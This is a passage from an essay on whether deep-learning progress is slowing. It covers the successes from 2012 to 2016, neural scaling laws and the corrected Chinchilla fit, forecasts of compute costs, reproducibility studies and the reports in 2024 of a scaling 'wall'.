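The second premise is that the old techniques produced a burst of results because many problems were waiting for them. The usual examples are the 2012 ImageNet contest, speech recognition at about the same time, machine translation between 2014 and 2016, Atari video games between 2013 and 2015, and the board game Go in 2016. All five were large advances, but some were better solutions to old problems, and some of the problems had not been waiting long.

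### How to recognise a new kind of problem

Two questions usually settle whether a problem is new in kind, meaning that no earlier system solved it usefully and that it needed new data, a new training signal or a new sort of output:

- Did any earlier system, with or without a neural network, do the job well enough for people to use it? If so, the advance is a better score on an old problem.
- What would an engineer have to change in a system that already works on something else? If new files of examples are enough, the advance is a new data set of the same form, or a new customer for an old method.

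ImageNet's object-detection contest, in which programs had to draw a box around each object in a photograph, used the same form of data set as an earlier contest, PASCAL VOC. The PASCAL VOC data set had 20 kinds of object and 5,717 fully labelled training photographs. ImageNet's had 200 kinds and 60,658 photographs, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The ImageNet contest was harder, but a program built for one contest could train on the other's data.

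Medicine has given deep learning new customers for a kind of problem it could already solve. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* reports that networks diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, about as well as ophthalmologists do. The task is to assign a picture to a category, so a classifier designed for cats and dogs only needs to be trained on new pictures labeled by doctors. A new kind of problem is not necessarily more important than a new use for an old one, since a reliable eye test is worth more to most people than a program that plays Atari.

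Usefulness is a matter of degree, and a system can become useful through a series of small improvements, none of them decisive on its own. Some of the judgments below are therefore close calls.

### Photographs

Each team in the main ImageNet contest received about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph and was right if one of them matched the label. The organisers allowed this because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The winners' error rates fell every year:

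| Year | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | Convolutional networks, 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Deeper convolutional networks | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | Residual networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6% |

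The figures up to 2014 cover entries that used only the photographs supplied. With extra training pictures, the 2012 winners had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They got that result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

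The network, later known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Convolution, backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent were all older techniques. The team added rectified units and code that split the network across the two cards. A smaller test network reached a given training error six times faster with rectified units than with S-shaped ones.

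The team also had to prevent overfitting. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to set the network's 60 million weights. The team used dropout and enlarged the training set by cropping the pictures at random positions and reflecting them.

Krizhevsky and colleagues were only partly right to expect further improvement "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one did worse even on its own training pictures. On new pictures, the deeper network's top guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, against 27.9% for the shallower one. Residual connections cut the deeper network's error to 25.0% without adding any parameters. Faster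 chips would have made the ordinary 34-layer network quicker to train, but would not have fixed its higher error.

The 2015 winner also beat the usual figure for human error, 5.1%, which comes from one person who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test pictures. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below that figure, 4.94%, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories (the contest included 120 breeds of dog) or from not knowing that a category was on the list.

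ImageNet provided a new source of data. Earlier collections of labelled pictures held tens of thousands of images, and the ImageNet team obtained millions by paying online workers to label photographs from the web. But the 2011 winner had the same sort of data, labels and output as AlexNet, so AlexNet's victory by itself was a better score on an existing problem. It may still have been part of a longer advance that made image classification useful. The best program's five guesses did not include the right answer for one photograph in four in 2011, one in six in 2012 and one in fifteen in 2014. If only the 2014 error rate was low enough for practical use, classification can count as a new kind of problem, solved gradually between 2010 and 2014.

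### Speech and translation

Speech recognition is an easier case to judge, because people were already using it. A recogniser's acoustic model estimates which fragment of speech a short stretch of sound represents. Bengio and colleagues write that long before 2009, researchers with specialised hardware had built neural acoustic models that could compete with the best alternatives. That year, two graduate students using ordinary graphics chips slightly beat the best result on a standard set of recordings. Essentially the same network beat the best systems for large vocabularies in 2010, and by 2012 Google was using a version of it for voice search on Android phones.

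A Microsoft team reported in 2011 that a deep network cut the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong from 27.4% to 18.5% on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. The network replaced one component of the recogniser and left the rest mostly unchanged. It learned from the same recordings and transcripts as the older models and produced the same output, so the result was an improvement on an old problem.

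Translation was also in daily use before networks took it over. The established method, phrase-based translation, learned translations of short phrases from pairs of translated sentences, then assembled them into new sentences. Networks could not compete at first because deep networks needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, as Sutskever, Vinyals and Le explain in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Their system got round this with two LSTMs. One read an English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers, and the other turned those numbers into French, one word at a time, until it produced an end-of-sentence marker.

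Training took about ten days on eight graphics chips and used 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. The usual score for translation, BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five networks together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system of any sort. Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it brought the first English words close to the first French ones.

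A fixed-length list of numbers represents long sentences poorly. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead kept a separate list for each source word and used attention to choose among them when producing each new word. This raised the translation score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, but much of the gap came from limiting the network's vocabulary to 30,000 words. On sentences that contained only known words, the network scored slightly higher, at 36.2 against 35.6.

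By 2016 Google had a neural translation system good enough to replace its phrase-based one. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation. In their experience, plain stacks worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections, a method introduced less than a year earlier for very deep image networks. They also used attention and broke rare words into pieces. On 500 English sentences translated into French, bilingual raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87 out of 6, the network 4.46 and human translators 4.82, so the network closed about three-fifths of the gap. On simple, isolated sentences from Google's own data, the network made 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system on average across several language pairs. *Fine-grained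 human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) notes that networks also significantly beat phrase-based systems in eight of nine language directions at a public contest in 2016.

Translation was an old problem but a new achievement for networks, because a network that can write a sentence of any length can in principle also write an answer, a summary or a computer program. Under the strict definition, the 2014 papers count only as a better score, which leaves out what turned out to be their most important result.

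### Atari and Go

Atari games have the best claim to be a new kind of problem. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a convolutional network the last four screens of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network estimated the total future reward for each possible joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one to keep finding new situations. It corrected its estimates using Watkins's rule from 1989.

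People had reason to expect this to fail. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself, and it rivalled the best human players with a network of one hidden layer. Similar attempts at chess, draughts and Go went less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a program into positions it would not otherwise have explored. Others had shown that combining this kind of learning with a neural network could make the estimates grow without limit.

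Training is unstable partly because successive screens are nearly identical and depend on what the program is currently doing. If it starts to favour moving left, it sees mostly the left side of the screen and learns little about the rest. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million moves and trained on random samples of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without this technique, called experience replay, which was also old. The team's contribution was to make these parts work together on raw images, with the same design and settings for every game.

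The 2013 system beat all earlier programs on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games and added a second stabilising measure, a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the training targets. DeepMind scored each game on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%, and treated 75% as human level. For example, if random play scores 100 points and the tester 1,100, a program needs 850 points to reach 75%. The program reached that level in 29 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as games in which it exceeded human performance, which slightly overstates the result because a program at 75% still scores below the tester.

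No working system had previously learned to act well from raw images and a reward. Earlier Atari programs depended on features their designers chose, and TD-Gammon received a compact description of the board. An engineer could not have made an image classifier play Breakout by training it on new data, because there were no correct answers to label the images with.

The Go work resembles the Atari work, but with more human help. DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained a convolutional network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. That network then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned from 30 million self-play positions to estimate who would win. During a game, a search program looked ahead, using the first network to choose which moves to examine. It judged the results with both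 the second network and quick simulated games. The best Go software had used such search programs for about a decade. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

This counts as a new kind of problem if one treats professional play as separate from amateur play, which is a matter of judgement. Earlier programs played at a good amateur level, which was useful to most people who wanted an opponent, and self-play was at least as old as TD-Gammon. But no earlier program could judge a Go position well enough to beat a professional on equal terms. Given how many attempts had failed, treating professional play as a separate problem seems reasonable.

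### What made the problems ready

A ready problem is an unsolved one that already has enough data or a simulator, enough computing power and a clear score. Of the five successes, photographs, speech and translation had millions of examples with answers from people. Atari had an emulator, a program that imitates the old console and can produce as many games as a researcher has the computing power to run. Go had records of human games and rules simple enough for a computer to generate more.

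The clear scores were error rates, BLEU, points, and wins, but a score also has to give feedback often enough. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so random exploration almost never produces a reward to learn from. The 2015 system did badly at it, even though it had the same emulator and computing power as in the games it mastered. The score must also measure what people want. When Google trained its translation network directly to raise BLEU, the score rose from 40.4 to 41.2, but the human raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44.

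Most of these tasks also tolerated errors. The ImageNet rules allowed five guesses, a user can repeat a misheard search, and a lost game does no harm. This tolerance affects when a solution becomes useful more than whether a network can learn the task. A classifier that mislabels 5% of photos can organise a holiday album, but that error rate would be unacceptable in a system that decides when a car should brake.

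Computing power was the condition that changed fastest. Training AlexNet took about 11 chip-days (the number of graphics chips multiplied by the days of training). The 2014 LSTM translator took about 80. Google's 2016 translation system took about 576 for one basic English-to-French model, and its chips were faster. A project of that size would hardly have been practical for the AlexNet team.

Some of these problems had been waiting to be solved, as Somers and others pictured them. Millions of translated sentences from parliaments and the United Nations were available before networks could make good use of them, and for decades Go had lacked only computing power and a method. But researchers prepared other problems only a few years before a network solved them. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and researchers introduced the Atari emulator as a test for learning programs shortly before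 DeepMind used it. The supply of problems ready for networks was therefore growing during the burst, although five cases are too few to say how fast.

### A fixed stock and a growing one

A small model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose there are 40 ready problems, and researchers solve a quarter of those remaining each year. If no others become ready, they solve 10 in the first year, 7.5 in the second and 5.6 in the third. Now suppose that growing data and computing power make r more problems ready each year. If S problems are ready at the start of a year, the number at the start of the next is

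S′ = ¾S + r

With r = 10, the new arrivals exactly replace the problems solved, and the yearly count stays at 10. An intermediate case, r = 4, is also worth following:

| Year | No new problems | 4 new problems a year | 10 new problems a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 |

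The numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, the yearly count approaches r in the long run, however large the original stock was. The original stock affects only the size and length of the burst. A burst can therefore end, and the count can fall for years, without a plateau following. In the middle column, someone who saw only the 26% decline over the first three years might expect the count to fall to zero, but it approaches 4.

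The two explanations make different predictions for the years after 2016. If the stock was fixed, new kinds of problems should become rare by about 2018, and the few that researchers still solve should be ones whose data and scores already existed in 2012. More data and faster chips should mainly improve scores on old problems. If the stock was growing, new kinds should keep appearing, and most should follow soon after a new data set, a new simulator or a level of computing power that nobody could afford in 2012. The best way to tell the two apart is to check when each problem solved after 2016 became ready, not just count the successes.

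New methods complicate this test, because they too can make problems ready. ImageNet's organisers tried to separate the effects of data and methods in object detection, where the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100 between 2013 and 2014. Each addition of training data they examined raised the score by 1 to 4 points. One team's new method added almost 6 points without any change in its data, and the organisers attributed most of the total rise to better methods. The sceptics make an exception for major new methods, so the clearest evidence against their argument would be a success that came from more data or faster chips alone.

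The model also fixes the share of ready problems that researchers solve at a quarter, yet the number of researchers was growing quickly. The ImageNet contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined and 36 in 2014 alone. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* reports that researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers online in 2018 as in 2009. If a much larger field solves the same number of new problems each year, each researcher contributes less on average, which is a form of diminishing returns even though progress continues.

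### Counting problems when one model does many things

By the strict definition, the five famous successes include one clear new kind of problem, Atari, and two arguable ones, Go and image classification. In speech and translation, deep learning achieved better scores on existing problems. All five count under a looser standard that includes any sudden, large advance, and people tend to remember the burst that way. Applying the strict definition only to later years then creates an apparent slowdown, even if there wasn't one.

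It is harder to decide what to count as one problem. DeepMind used the same design for 49 Atari games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. This could count as one solved problem or as 49 attempts with 29 successes. The residual networks of 2015 won the ImageNet classification contest and four others for locating and outlining objects. Translation among 100 languages involves 9,900 directions, so counting each direction separately would make almost any year look very successful.

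Counting each combination of data source, training signal and output only once avoids most of this inflation. The Atari games then count as one kind of problem, and all the translation directions count as another. The rule works well up to 2016, when nearly every success had its own project, data and network.

Counting projects fails for a general model, meaning one that learns from a broad mass of text or other data and then handles many tasks. If such a model can write a working program from a description, nobody may have run a project to achieve that, and the training signal was the same as for everything else the model does. The model would add one success to the count, or none. Progress could then seem to stop in the years when a single system was replacing dozens of separate ones.

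A workable remedy is to ask what a task would have required if someone had built a separate system for it. Writing programs from descriptions counts as a new kind of problem because it would have needed a new source of data and a new sort of output, and no earlier system did it usefully. Translating one more pair of languages doesn't count as new. This test involves imagining a project that never took place, so the totals for recent years are less certain than those for 2012 to 2016. A list of tasks, with the reason for including each, is therefore better evidence than a yearly count.

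## Diminishing returns on a single task

Whether returns on a task have diminished can depend on how one measures progress. The winning error rate in the main ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013, and from 6.7% in 2014 to 3.6% in 2015. The first drop was larger in percentage points (4.7 versus 3.1), but the second removed a larger share of the remaining errors (46% versus 29%). At about the time Deng said that most of the easy gains were gone, progress was slowing by the first measure but speeding up by the second.

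Neither count includes the computing or data used. The first half of premise 3 is best read as a claim about how much more computing or data the next reduction in error requires, and researchers have since measured this in some detail.

### Formulas for the falling error

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a network's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. The best-known ones describe Transformers that learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their error is measured as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a test text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, one given a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30, and one given a probability of one has a loss of zero.

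Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found three laws:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, and N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the training compute, assuming it is divided well between a larger network and longer training. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that set the height of each curve and depend on how the text is split into tokens. Each law applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance.

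With N₀ at 8.8 × 10¹³, the first law gives a loss of 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for a billion. Adding 90 million parameters to the smallest model lowers the loss by 0.54, and adding another 900 million lowers it by 0.45. Each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size.

Returns on such a curve diminish from the start. They were diminishing in 2012, during the burst, and in 2017. A researcher who reports that gains now take more resources than they used to may therefore be describing the ordinary shape of the curve, and the report alone isn't evidence of how near the end is.

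Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their curves, but they noted that one had to come before the loss reached zero. Nobody can predict text perfectly, since many words could follow "My favourite colour is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this limit into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The DeepMind team fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the results of more than 400 models, the largest of which had over 16 billion parameters.

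The fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and could not reproduce the constants. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The floor, E, was originally 1.69. For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original constants leave about 0.23 of reducible loss and the corrected ones about 0.16. The estimated room for improvement is therefore almost a third smaller, although both fits use much the same experiments.

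### What it costs to halve an error

If the computing budget C is always divided in the best way between N and D, Hoffmann's formula reduces to

L − E = k/C^γ

where k is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β). To halve the reducible loss, the budget has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/γ). An exponent of 0.5 gives 2², or 4, and an exponent of 0.1 gives 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

| Exponent γ | Computing needed to halve the reducible error | Reduction from ten times more computing |
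|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 68% |
| 0.178 | 49 times | 34% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times | 11% |

The corrected constants give γ = 0.178, while Kaplan's law for computing has an exponent of 0.050, but the two exponents describe different quantities. The first applies only to the reducible part of the loss and implies that halving that part takes about 50 times the computing. Kaplan's applies to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove, and implies that halving it takes about a million times the computing. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that fitting a law of Kaplan's form to Hoffmann's data also yields about 0.05. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, halving the reducible part lowers the total only to 1.9, a fall of 5%. Halving the total would mean reaching 1.0, which no amount of computing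 could achieve because it is below the floor.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use more computing power. Given ten times as much, Kaplan's team recommended making the network 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan's team testing small networks and leaving some parameters out of the count. When Pearce and Song recalculated Hoffmann's results for small networks with the same parameters left out, they got nearly the same recommendation as Kaplan's team.

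Laboratories had followed the earlier advice and built networks that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann's team tested its own recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used the same amount of computation with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The team reports that Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

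The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is little more than 1% lower, yet it is clearly better at answering examination questions. Scaling laws predict how the loss will fall, but a separate measurement is needed to find out how well a model with a given loss performs on a task.

Scaling-law predictions also become less reliable the further they are extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to the training runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the losses of those that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two groups widened.

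### A forecast of unaffordable progress

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020) is the most thorough attempt to base a forecast on diminishing returns. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues analysed 1,058 papers, using published results from many teams rather than training one design at many sizes, to see how error had fallen as the field used more computing. They enlarged the study to 1,527 papers in 2022.

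Under standard statistical assumptions, error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the network must grow in proportion to the data, it also needs at least four times the parameters. The computation needed for training is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold.

The published record was much worse than this. For each benchmark, Thompson's team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the computing used. On ImageNet, now counting only a program's first guess, they found that halving the error took more than 5,000 times the computing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,500 to 17,500. The fitted slopes imply a factor of about 1,400 for answering questions on a passage of text and about 65,000 for locating objects in photographs. The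 factor for picking out names in text was over 100 billion, though the team called that result preliminary.

Most papers did not report how much computing power their models used. The main ImageNet estimate is based on 80 models, the one for object detection on 20, and those for question answering and named-entity recognition on 12 each.

The team then extended the lines to chosen targets and priced the computing at current rates. The costs in the two versions, in dollars and rounded to the nearest power of ten, were:

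| Benchmark and target error | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1% | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Object detection (COCO), 30% | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Object detection (COCO), 10% | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Names in text (CoNLL), 2% | 10³⁵ | 10²² |

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that if current trends held, the cost of computing would soon make important targets impossible, and the field would have to find much more efficient methods or move to other kinds of machine learning. This is close to the sceptics' fourth step, except that the obstacle is money rather than a shortage of ideas.

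Critics of the 2020 version objected that it relied on results from many separate papers and ignored controlled experiments, run since 2017, that measured how a single design improves with scale. Papers differ in their data, tuning and aims as well as in computing power, so a trend line fitted across them combines the effects of all these differences.

The 2022 version cites many of these experiments and argues that they can mislead. A design can appear to scale well because its small versions are bad. In the extreme case, suppose a record-holding network became useless if its training were one operation shorter. Its scaling curve would be extremely steep, but its prospects would be no better than before. A family of image networks called NASNet had a very steep curve. If the curve had continued, a NASNet trained with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have reached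 an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record, but no NASNet had done so.

The reply is a reasonable warning about NASNet, but it does less to defend the projections, because the team's method proved unstable. Between the two versions, the fitted power for object detection dropped from around 50 to 16. The team also found that the same data could plausibly fit a curve in which computing rises exponentially with performance. With that curve, the projected cost of reaching a 1% error on ImageNet is $10⁷⁵, compared with $10¹⁶ for the straight line. Because two acceptable fits differ by a factor of 10⁵⁹, the data cannot support a forecast that far out.

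The best error rate in object detection fell from 46.7% in 2020 to 38.7% by 2022. The trend fitted in 2020 implied that this improvement would take roughly 10,000 times more computing and cost something like $10 billion. The 2022 fit puts the cost of reaching 38.7% at about $100,000. Researchers had found better methods, as the paper concluded they would have to, but they did so within two years and while still using deep learning.

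For ImageNet, the 2022 version projected that reaching an error of 5% would take about 10²⁶ operations and a billion dollars. Companies have since used that much computing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and roughly half a billion dollars to train, or about a tenth of the projected price per operation. But Grok 4 is a general language model. Nobody has really tested the projection for a 5% error on ImageNet, because the large laboratories turned their attention elsewhere when published results had improved only slightly on the 2022 record of 9.0%.

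Some of the targets were also poor measures of anything useful. The 2020 version gave the cost of reducing the "error" in English-to-French translation to 10%, which would mean a BLEU score of 90 out of 100. An excellent translator whose wording differed from the reference translation would score far lower. The target of 1% error on ImageNet has a similar problem, because each photograph has only one official label. The lowest achievable error on such tests is well above zero for reasons unrelated to deep learning.

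### The falling price of an old result

Each new record took more computing, but the amount needed to match an old one fell quickly. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 44 times less computing than it had in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimated 22,000-fold saving for language models between 2012 and 2023.

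Thompson's figures allow the two trends to be combined. Adding the year of publication to the ImageNet analysis gave

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 log₁₀(C) − 0.022t

where C is computing and t is time in years. Three years of better methods therefore did as much as ten times more computing. With methods frozen, halving the error would take over 40,000 times the computing. With computing frozen, better methods alone would take nearly 14 years to do it. If computing also grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach's team cites for notable models, the error would halve in about five years.

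That calculation assumes both trends continue, and neither has to. Budgets cannot grow fourfold a year forever, since they would eventually exceed the world's income. The sound part of Thompson's argument is that a field relying on rapidly growing budgets to keep a steady pace will slow down when the budgets stop growing, unless methods improve faster.

### Gains that disappeared on inspection

All these measurements use published scores without checking them. In several specialised areas, researchers who repeated the comparisons found much less progress than had been reported.

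The clearest case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can find pictures similar to a given one. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a standard method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of the comparisons were unfair. One widely cited paper used a stronger network than the methods it was compared with. Most papers also chose their settings using the test results, and many copied low scores for the older methods from a flawed earlier implementation.

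Musgrave's team gave 14 methods the same network, tuned each one without using the test set, and averaged ten training runs. A method from 2006 found a correct nearest match for 68.1% of bird photographs, and none of the newer methods did better. The best results from thirteen years of newer methods were 85.5% on cars, against 81.8% for the 2006 method, and 76.2% on products for sale, against 73.1%.

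Recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, did even worse. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) could reproduce only seven of 18 neural methods from leading conferences with reasonable effort. Simple, well-tuned methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked, often beat six of those seven. On one collection of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item among the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural method. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

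Research on pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting weights, lacked comparisons between methods. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* and found that a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of data set and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Some recent methods repeated ideas from 1989. Blalock's team could not tell how much the field had progressed in three decades, which does not mean that it had made no progress.

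These studies give some support to Hinton's complaint that conferences were full of minor variations. They also suggest that returns in some areas had fallen further than published scores implied. But they concern rival refinements of an established approach, in areas their authors had reason to suspect. The same studies confirm larger gains. Blalock and colleagues found that pruning shrinks networks considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. In Musgrave's experiments, a network trained on ImageNet without metric learning scored 51% on the birds, and the basic method of 2006 added 17 points. The evidence for the fall in ImageNet error after 2012 is stronger still, because the teams competed on a common test set and later networks depended on the same advances.

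Recommendation is the exception, because the studies there cast doubt on whether deep learning had beaten older methods at all. The burst of progress did not extend to every task with plenty of data.

### Announcements of a wall

Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with an essay in the magazine Nautilus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities and may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words rather than how well it understands them. As in 2018, he proposed adding rule-based methods.

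The essay is right that no theory guarantees the scaling laws will hold through the next tenfold increase in scale, and that loss only indirectly measures what people want. But the gap between loss and usefulness does not favour either side. Loss could keep falling without making a model more useful, or a tiny fall could accompany a large improvement, as with Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann's paper, which appeared the same month as the essay, showed that the largest models of the day had been wasting much of their computing. Some of the apparent difficulty of going further came from a mistake in dividing the computing budget between model size and training data, which laboratories could correct at once.

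More specific evidence came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and since left OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer that he expected scaling to continue.

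The people who complained and the people who replied may have been describing the same scaling curve. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.157, the corrected formula predicts that ten times the computing will lower it by 0.053, the next tenfold increase by 0.035, and the one after that by 0.023. Each step takes ten times as much computing as the last and lowers the loss by about a third less. A laboratory that expected the same improvement each time would be disappointed even if the scaling law held exactly. The news reports compared models with their makers' expectations but did not report their losses, so they could not show whether the law had failed.

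A shortage of text would cause a more serious slowdown. If the supply of training text had stopped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the third term of the formula would have stayed at 0.075 however large the network grew, and the loss could not have fallen below about 1.89. Laboratories used far more text, but good text is finite, and a shortage of it was one explanation people offered at the time. Altman's and Amodei's statements are also somewhat less reliable because both men were raising money to build larger models.

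OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman said it would be the company's last model without chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The laboratories were already putting more effort into training models to reason in this way, and the disappointing returns on pretraining led them to shift computing toward that training.

### When a small gain makes a new use possible

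The evidence supports the first half of premise 3. On a fixed task, further gains take more and more resources, and for some tasks the published gains were smaller than they seemed. The second half, that researchers are solving fewer new kinds of problems, does not follow from the first, because usefulness need not rise in proportion to accuracy.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If mistakes are independent and the chance of a mistake at each step is p, the chance of finishing the job is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that halving p takes 50 times as much computing, which is close to the figure for halving the reducible loss of language models.

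| Mistakes per step | Computing, relative to the first row | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2% |
| 2% | 50 | 13% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 125,000 | 61% |
| 0.25% | 6,250,000 | 78% |

The first column shows diminishing returns, with gains of 2 points, then 1, then a half, each requiring much more computing. Yet over the same range, the system goes from useless to fairly dependable at doing the job. If computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, they would supply the factor of 125,000 in a little over eight years, without any improvement in methods. The table treats mistakes as independent, but real ones are not. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better than the table suggests, and one that repeats the same mistake whenever it meets a certain kind of step would do worse on jobs that contain that step.

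The same arithmetic can rule out some uses. If a job tolerates only one mistake in 100,000 steps and the system makes one in 100, the error rate has to halve about ten times. At 50 times the computing per halving, that would require about 10¹⁷ times as much computing, which no budget could cover.

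## New kinds of problem solved since 2017

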